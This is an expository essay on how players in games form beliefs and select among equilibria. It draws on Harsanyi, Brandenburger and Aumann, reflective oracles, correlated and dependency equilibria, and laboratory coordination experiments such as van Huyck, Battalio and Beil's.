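Suppose that in matching pennies each player gets a small private bonus for playing heads, equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10 cents. If you think your opponent is equally likely to play heads or tails, only the bonus matters, so you play heads whenever it is positive. You have a reason for your choice, but your opponent doesn't know your bonus, so he should give heads a probability of 1/2. The same reasoning applies to his choice, so your belief that he is equally likely to play either side is also correct.

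No other probabilities would last. If you thought he would play heads with a probability of 0.6, you would expect to win 20 cents on average by playing heads and lose 20 cents by playing tails. That difference is larger than any possible bonus, so you would always play heads, and he would respond by always playing tails. The bonuses have much the same effect as the small random error in the liar's case, which turned a jump in the response function into a steep slope. Harsanyi found that in almost all games the players' behaviour approaches a mixed equilibrium as the disturbances shrink.

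On this account, you should be 50% confident that you will play heads until you learn your bonus, and then nearly certain one way or the other. This change doesn't affect your opponent, because he never learns your bonus.

Brandenburger and Aumann (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, go further and treat a player's mixed strategy as the other player's belief, or *conjecture*, about which definite action that player will choose. They prove that in a two-player game the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows the other's payoffs and conjecture, and knows that the other is rational.

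To see why, suppose you are 70% confident that your opponent will play heads. Your best response is heads. He knows your conjecture, your payoffs and that you are rational, so he is certain that you will play heads, and his best response is tails. But you know the same about him, so you should be certain that he will play tails, not 70% confident of heads. The only conjectures that avoid such contradictions are that each player is equally likely to play heads or tails. More generally, a player can give positive probability only to actions that are best responses to the other's conjecture, which is Nash's condition from 1951. For three or more players, Brandenburger and Aumann need stronger assumptions.

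This result doesn't require anyone to be uncertain about their own action. You might be sure that you will play heads while your opponent is 50% confident that you will. Only the players' beliefs about each other have to fit together.

Larrouy and Lecouteux object that theories of this kind don't tell players what to do. The theorist starts from an equilibrium and then finds beliefs that would make it rational, so the beliefs can't explain why the players chose it. They quote Aumann and Brandenburger, who describe their own system of beliefs as a language for talking about actions, payoffs and beliefs, not a source of advice.

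Larrouy and Lecouteux suggest instead that a player forms her beliefs by imagining what she would do in the other player's position. In the Stag Hunt, a hunter might imagine that her partner expects her to hunt the stag, conclude that he will hunt it too, and therefore hunt it herself. They argue that a rational player's beliefs about the other player may vary with her own action. Such a player need not be in equilibrium, since an action can look best when she expects to take it even if she would do better by switching while the other player's action stayed the same. The question of whether such beliefs are reasonable when the other player can't observe her choice resembles the dispute over evidential and causal readings of the response function.

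### Programs that predict each other

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, imagine two computer programs that play matching pennies and can read each other's code. If both could predict perfectly, the program that wants to match would choose the same side as its opponent, and its opponent would choose the opposite side, so no pair of choices would be consistent. If each tried to predict the other by running its code, neither would finish.

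Their solution is an *oracle*, an imaginary device that programs can query to find out whether the probability that some program outputs 1 is greater than a number p, even when that program itself uses the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. An oracle whose answers meet these conditions is *reflective*.

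A program can ask the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. This is the probabilistic liar as a computer program. The oracle can answer yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem to prove that some oracle is reflective for all such questions at once.

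A program can use this oracle to make decisions. Suppose it has two actions, 0 and 1, with utilities between 0 and 1. It describes a second program that outputs 1 with a probability of

(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2,

where u₀ and u₁ are the expected utilities of the two actions. This is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The decision-making program asks the oracle whether the probability is above 1/2, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. If action 1 is a train worth 0.8 and action 0 a bus worth 0.6, the probability is 0.6, so it takes the train.

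When several such programs play a game, each program's utilities depend on what the others do, which depends on the oracle's answers to their questions. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the programs play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective for those questions. In matching pennies, a reflective oracle must answer each program at random, giving each of the two answers with probability 1/2. The programs have no randomising device of their own, so their mixed strategies come entirely from the oracle.

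They also prove that, in the other direction, a suitable finite set of questions can be turned into a game whose Nash equilibria provide the oracle's answers. The liar program needs a game with three players. One player's probability of choosing 1 represents the oracle's probability of answering yes, and the other two play a variant of matching pennies that forces one of them to copy that probability. In equilibrium, the oracle answers yes with probability 1/2. The liar paradox and matching pennies are therefore closely related mathematically.

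Programs of this kind are reconsidering players. They use causal decision theory, so each one calculates what would happen if it changed its own action while the other programs stayed the same. As Row in Conitzer's game, such a program would choose up, because up is always better, and would get 2. It could not get 3.5 by mixing, even though the other program can consult the oracle about Row's probabilities.

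The programs also don't necessarily play the best equilibrium, because for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads them to play it. In the Stag Hunt, one oracle leads both programs to hunt the stag and another leads both to hunt hares. Each program makes its best response in either case.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) applies reflective oracles to games with many moves, including games the players don't know in advance. The paper points out that assuming a Nash equilibrium doesn't explain why players would learn to play any particular one. The best fixed point rule gives a player a reason to prefer one equilibrium to another, but the argument for the rule assumed she picks and her opponent only responds.

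## If both players choose their beliefs, do they reach the best equilibrium?

So far, one player has picked her best fixed point while the other has only responded. AlexMennen is less sure what happens when both players pick, but expects them to at least reach Pareto-optimal Nash equilibria. An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another.

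The players can't reach a Pareto-optimal equilibrium in every game if we compare equilibria with all possible outcomes. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. It isn't Pareto-optimal, because both would do better if they both cooperated. It is more plausible that the players won't end up in one equilibrium when another equilibrium would be better for at least one of them and worse for neither.

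### Two hunters

Suppose two hunters, Rosa and Mina, play the Stag Hunt with different payoffs from before. If both hunt the stag, each gets 4. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 whatever the other hunter does.

If Rosa's credence that Mina will hunt the stag is q, the stag is worth 4q to her and the hare is worth 3. She should hunt the stag only if q is at least 3/4. The game has three equilibria:

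| Equilibrium | Chance that each hunts the stag | Expected payoff to each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both hunt the stag | 1 | 4 |
| Both mix | 3/4 | 3 |
| Both hunt hares | 0 | 3 |

Hunting the stag together is better for both hunters than either of the other equilibria, so AlexMennen's claim predicts that they will hunt it together. If each is certain that the other will hunt the stag, both hunt it and both are right. They are also right if each is certain that the other will hunt a hare, because both then hunt hares. Like the depositors at a bank, neither hunter can choose between these outcomes alone. If Rosa becomes hopeful and hunts the stag while Mina remains doubtful and hunts a hare, Rosa catches nothing.

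To justify her hope, Rosa needs some reason to think that Mina is hopeful too. Their shared preference for the stag is not enough, because Mina will hunt it only if she is confident enough that Rosa will, which depends on how confident she thinks Rosa is about her, and so on. If each expects the other to be doubtful, the same reasoning supports hunting hares. Rosa's reason might be that she believes Mina also follows the best fixed point rule and expects Rosa to follow it. If she thinks Mina will otherwise hunt a hare, she must be at least 75% confident that Mina does both before hunting the stag.

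### An evening out

Now suppose that Rosa and Mina want to spend an evening together but can't contact each other. Rosa would rather go to a concert and Mina would rather see a film. Each cell gives Rosa's payoff, then Mina's.

| | Mina goes to the concert | Mina goes to the film |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rosa goes to the concert | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Rosa goes to the film | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Economists call this game the *battle of the sexes*, because the original story was about a husband and wife. Meeting at the concert and meeting at the film are both equilibria, and both are Pareto-optimal, so the players can't use Pareto-optimality to choose between them.

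If each follows the best fixed point rule as though the other will simply respond, Rosa becomes certain that they will meet at the concert and Mina that they will meet at the film. They go to different places, so both are wrong, both get 0, and the result isn't even a Nash equilibrium. Either belief would have been accurate if the other player had responded to it, but they can't both be accurate.

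The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each player goes to her own favourite with probability 2/3. Rosa then gets 2 with probability 2/3 × 1/3 and 1 with the same probability, for an average of 2/3. Mina's average is also 2/3. This is the only equilibrium that gives them equal payoffs, but each would get at least 1 in either of the other equilibria.

### Sharing a coin

If Rosa and Mina can both see the same coin toss, they can agree to go to the concert on heads and to the film on tails. Each then gets 1.5 on average. Their agreement is a correlated equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, because no player can gain by ignoring her signal (here, the coin) while the others follow theirs.

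The players can't get 1.5 each by randomising independently. Their payoffs add up to 3 if they meet and 0 if they don't, so they would have to be certain of meeting. Without coordinating their choices, they can be certain of meeting only if neither randomises, and then one gets 2 and the other gets 1. The best equal payoff they can get independently is 0.75 each, when each is equally likely to go to either place.

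Stuart Armstrong pointed out in a comment on AlexMennen's post that picking good equilibria depends on whether the players have a joint source of randomness. The coin changes their beliefs about combinations of choices. Before the toss, Rosa gives a probability of 1/2 to going to the concert herself and 1/2 to Mina going, just as she would if they chose separately at random. But if they chose separately, each of the four combinations would have a probability of 1/4, whereas with the coin there is a 1/2 chance that both go to the concert and a 1/2 chance that both go to the film. A response function that acts on joint distributions can represent this difference.

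Rosa and Mina must still agree on which coin to use. Following one that lands heads 90% of the time would also be a correlated equilibrium, but it would give Rosa 1.9 on average and Mina 1.1.

Shared randomness can help even when players want the same thing. In *Buridan's ass in coordination games*, Jessica Taylor considers players who need to choose the same option but have slightly inaccurate information about its value. Suppose two friends are trying to meet at one of two cafés. The first is worth 1 to each of them and the second is worth v, which each friend estimates with a small random error. As v rises, each friend's probability of choosing the second café goes from 0 to 1. The errors make this probability change continuously, so for some value of v, one friend is equally likely to choose either café. The two then miss each other half the time, whatever the other friend does.

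Now suppose both friends see the same random number t, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, and each chooses the second café if her estimate of v is above t. They miss each other only if t falls between their two estimates. If the estimates never differ by more than 0.02, the chance of this is at most 10%.

### What would the other player have believed?

AlexMennen admits that the claim about two pickers has a gap. To say what happens when both players choose their beliefs, we need to know what would happen if one of them chose differently. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that this always requires an assumption, and that classical game theory assumes the other players' strategies would stay the same. The table compares that assumption with two alternatives, for cases where both players make the same one.

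| What each player assumes about the other's strategy if her own were different | Stag Hunt | Battle of the sexes | Prisoner's dilemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It would stay the same | any of the three equilibria | any of the three equilibria | both defect |
| It would be a best response to hers | both hunt the stag | each goes to her own favourite, and both get 0 | both defect |
| It would change in the same way as hers | both hunt the stag | each chooses at random, and both get 0.75 | both cooperate |

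None of these assumptions gives AlexMennen's result in all three games. If each player assumes that the other's strategy will stay the same, they can still end up in a bad equilibrium. If each assumes that the other will respond, they go to different places in the battle of the sexes. If each assumes that the other will change in the same way, they do better in the prisoner's dilemma, but mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium. The random choice in the battle of the sexes is not an equilibrium either, because if Mina is equally likely to go to either place, Rosa does better by going to the concert.

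### Treating your own choice as evidence

Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that people lack probabilities for actions they are free to perform, but he later developed an equilibrium concept in which one player's choice can be evidence about another's. In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn (2007) uses this concept to explain how cooperation could be rational in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, in a paper also titled *Dependency Equilibria*, call the players' beliefs "entangled" because the choices are causally independent but the players need not treat them as probabilistically independent.

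Roughly, a *dependency equilibrium* is a joint distribution in which each action a player might take is best for her, given what taking it indicates about the other player. Suppose both hunters hunt the stag with probability 0.3, each hunts it alone with probability 0.1, and both hunt hares with probability 0.5. When Rosa hunts the stag, the probability that Mina does too is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, so hunting the stag is worth 3 on average, the same as a hare. The same is true for Mina, so this is a dependency equilibrium, although each expects only 3. Many other distributions are also dependency equilibria, so allowing correlated beliefs makes choosing an equilibrium harder.

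Fourny (2019) comes closer to a unique answer. In his theory, players are transparent to each other. If no two outcomes give a player the same payoff, a game has at most one equilibrium and may have none. Any such equilibrium is Pareto-optimal, so in the prisoner's dilemma it can't be mutual defection, which is the only Nash equilibrium. His theory therefore doesn't support a claim about Nash equilibria either.

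Transparency doesn't always lead to a good outcome. In *Superrationality in arbitrary games*, Kosoy (2015) considers programs that can read each other's code before playing the prisoner's dilemma. One program cooperates with probability p if the other begins with the same code, and otherwise defects. Two of these programs form a Nash equilibrium whether p is 1 or 0.1, because changing the code of either would make the other defect. Kosoy proposes a way to limit such threats, but leaves open whether it always leads to Pareto-optimal results and whether shared random bits would make a difference.

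Abram Demski is also sceptical about cooperation that relies on players believing that their choices are correlated, because he knows of no account of how agents would learn to cooperate this way. Meulemans and colleagues provide a partial account. They study agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, so an agent's choice can be evidence about what similar agents will do.

In one of their examples, two identical agents repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma. Each cares only about the current round, so threats of future punishment have no effect. Each starts with some credence that the other is an exact copy, and otherwise treats the other's strategy as an independent draw from a large set. At first both defect, but each round in which they act alike is evidence that they are copies. Once an agent is more than 50% confident of this, it cooperates.

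Suppose the initial credence is 0.3, and let m be the probability that an independently drawn strategy would have defected in every round so far. By Bayes' rule, each agent's credence that the other is a copy is then

0.3/(0.3 + 0.7m).

This is about 0.42 when m is 0.6 and 0.52 when m is 0.4. Once m falls below 3/7, the agents switch to cooperating and never stop. If m never falls that low, they defect forever. Both outcomes are equilibria in Meulemans and colleagues' sense, and the agents' initial beliefs determine which one they reach.

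Meulemans and colleagues argue that simplicity favours a high initial credence that the other player is a copy of oneself, because a world with two identical agents takes roughly half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. This argument is good for two copies of the same program but weaker for two people who have just met. If Rosa thinks that Mina would otherwise hunt the stag half the time, she needs to be more than 50% confident that Mina's choice will match hers to hunt it herself.

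Someone who treats her own choice as evidence in this way is reading the response function evidentially. A correlated equilibrium doesn't require that reading. If the coin lands tails and Rosa goes to the concert anyway, she still expects Mina to go to the film.

### Rules for picking an equilibrium

Economists have proposed several rules that players could use without settling the question about counterfactuals. In a 1988 book, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten distinguished two of them. One equilibrium *payoff-dominates* another if it is better for every player. Hunting the stag together payoff-dominates hunting hares. *Risk dominance* depends on how much players lose if they are wrong about each other. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant action is the one that is better if the other player is equally likely to choose either. At those odds, hunting the stag is worth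 2 to Rosa on average and hunting hares is worth 3, so hunting hares is risk-dominant.

Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, but Harsanyi abandoned it in a 1995 paper in favour of risk dominance. The best fixed point rule, applied to both players' beliefs at once, favours payoff dominance. This works well if each player is sure the other uses the same rule, but risk dominance is safer if they have no idea what the other will do.

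Experience may reinforce the hunters' initial doubts about each other. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* explains that Bayesian players learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs give positive probability to what the others actually do. But suppose both hunters start with a credence of 0.6 that the other will hunt the stag, and both hunt hares. Each sees the other hunting hares and becomes more confident that avoiding the stag was right.

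Players can also use features of a game that don't affect the payoffs to coordinate. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they hadn't agreed on a place. More than half chose Grand Central Station. Such a *focal point* could help Rosa and Mina if, for example, the concert was the only event they had talked about.

Sometimes an option is easier to coordinate on because being worse makes it stand out. "'Other-Play' for Zero-Shot Coordination" (Hu et al., 2020) describes a game in which two players who can't communicate each pull one of ten levers, and are rewarded only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If the players can't tell the nine apart and choose among them at random, they match only 1/9 of the time, so their expected reward is about 0.11. If both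 choose the tenth, they are certain to get 0.9. Players who followed a rule of aiming for the best equilibrium would therefore do much worse than players who both chose the tenth lever.

Whether optimism leads players to the best equilibrium depends on what they are optimistic about. In *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs*, Gui and Taşkesen (2025) study players who adopt the most favourable belief in a set of possible ones. These beliefs concern how random disturbances affect the payoffs of different actions, and each player takes the others' strategies as given. Without disturbances, two hunters who expect each other to hunt hares have nothing to be optimistic about, so both hunt hares.

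### Coordination in the laboratory

van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested whether people find the best equilibrium in a game that resembles a stag hunt with many hunters. Groups of 14 to 16 people each chose a whole number from 1 to 7. In dollars, each person earned

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number).

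The game has seven equilibria in pure strategies, one for each number that everyone might choose. If everyone chooses 7, each earns $1.30, and if everyone chooses 1, each earns $0.70. But someone who chooses 7 when another person chooses 1 gets only $0.10.

In the first round, about 31% of the 107 participants chose 7 and only 2% chose 1. After three rounds, the lowest number chosen in every group was 1, and by the tenth round 72% of participants chose 1. When van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had the same two people play the game together in every round, most pairs settled on 7.

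Group size matters because one doubtful person is enough to spoil the result. Suppose you are choosing between 7 and 1, and expect everyone else to choose one of these two numbers. You should choose 7 only if you are at least 50% confident that all the others will. In a pair, you need to be 50% confident in just one person, but in a group of 15 you would need to be about 95% confident in each of the other 14, if they choose independently.

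Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, notes that participants in these experiments were uncertain only about each other's choices. They knew the payoffs, so they could see that everyone would do best if they all chose 7.

How much players lose by being wrong also matters. Goeree and Holt ran experiments in which people in groups of two or three each chose a level of effort, and the lowest level in the group affected everyone's earnings. Making effort more expensive did not change the set of Nash equilibria, but people chose lower levels of effort. Payoff dominance doesn't predict this, because the highest level was still the best equilibrium for everyone.

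*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (2020) combines data from eight earlier experiments on the Stag Hunt with a new one. It finds that more people hunt the stag when they need less confidence in their partner for this to be worthwhile. But risk dominance doesn't reliably predict what most people will do. Most people hunt the stag in some games where it isn't risk-dominant, and most avoid it in some games where it is.

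Some economists think that coordination failures are the exception, both in laboratories and outside them. People can often talk to each other, start in small groups, or show what they expect in other ways. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1993) tested whether auctioning the right to play would help. Before each round of a nine-person coordination game, 18 people bid for the nine places. They bid the price so high that only the best equilibrium would repay it, and the winners learned to play that equilibrium. Bidding that much made sense only for people who expected the others to play for the best equilibrium, so the price gave each player evidence that the others expected it too.
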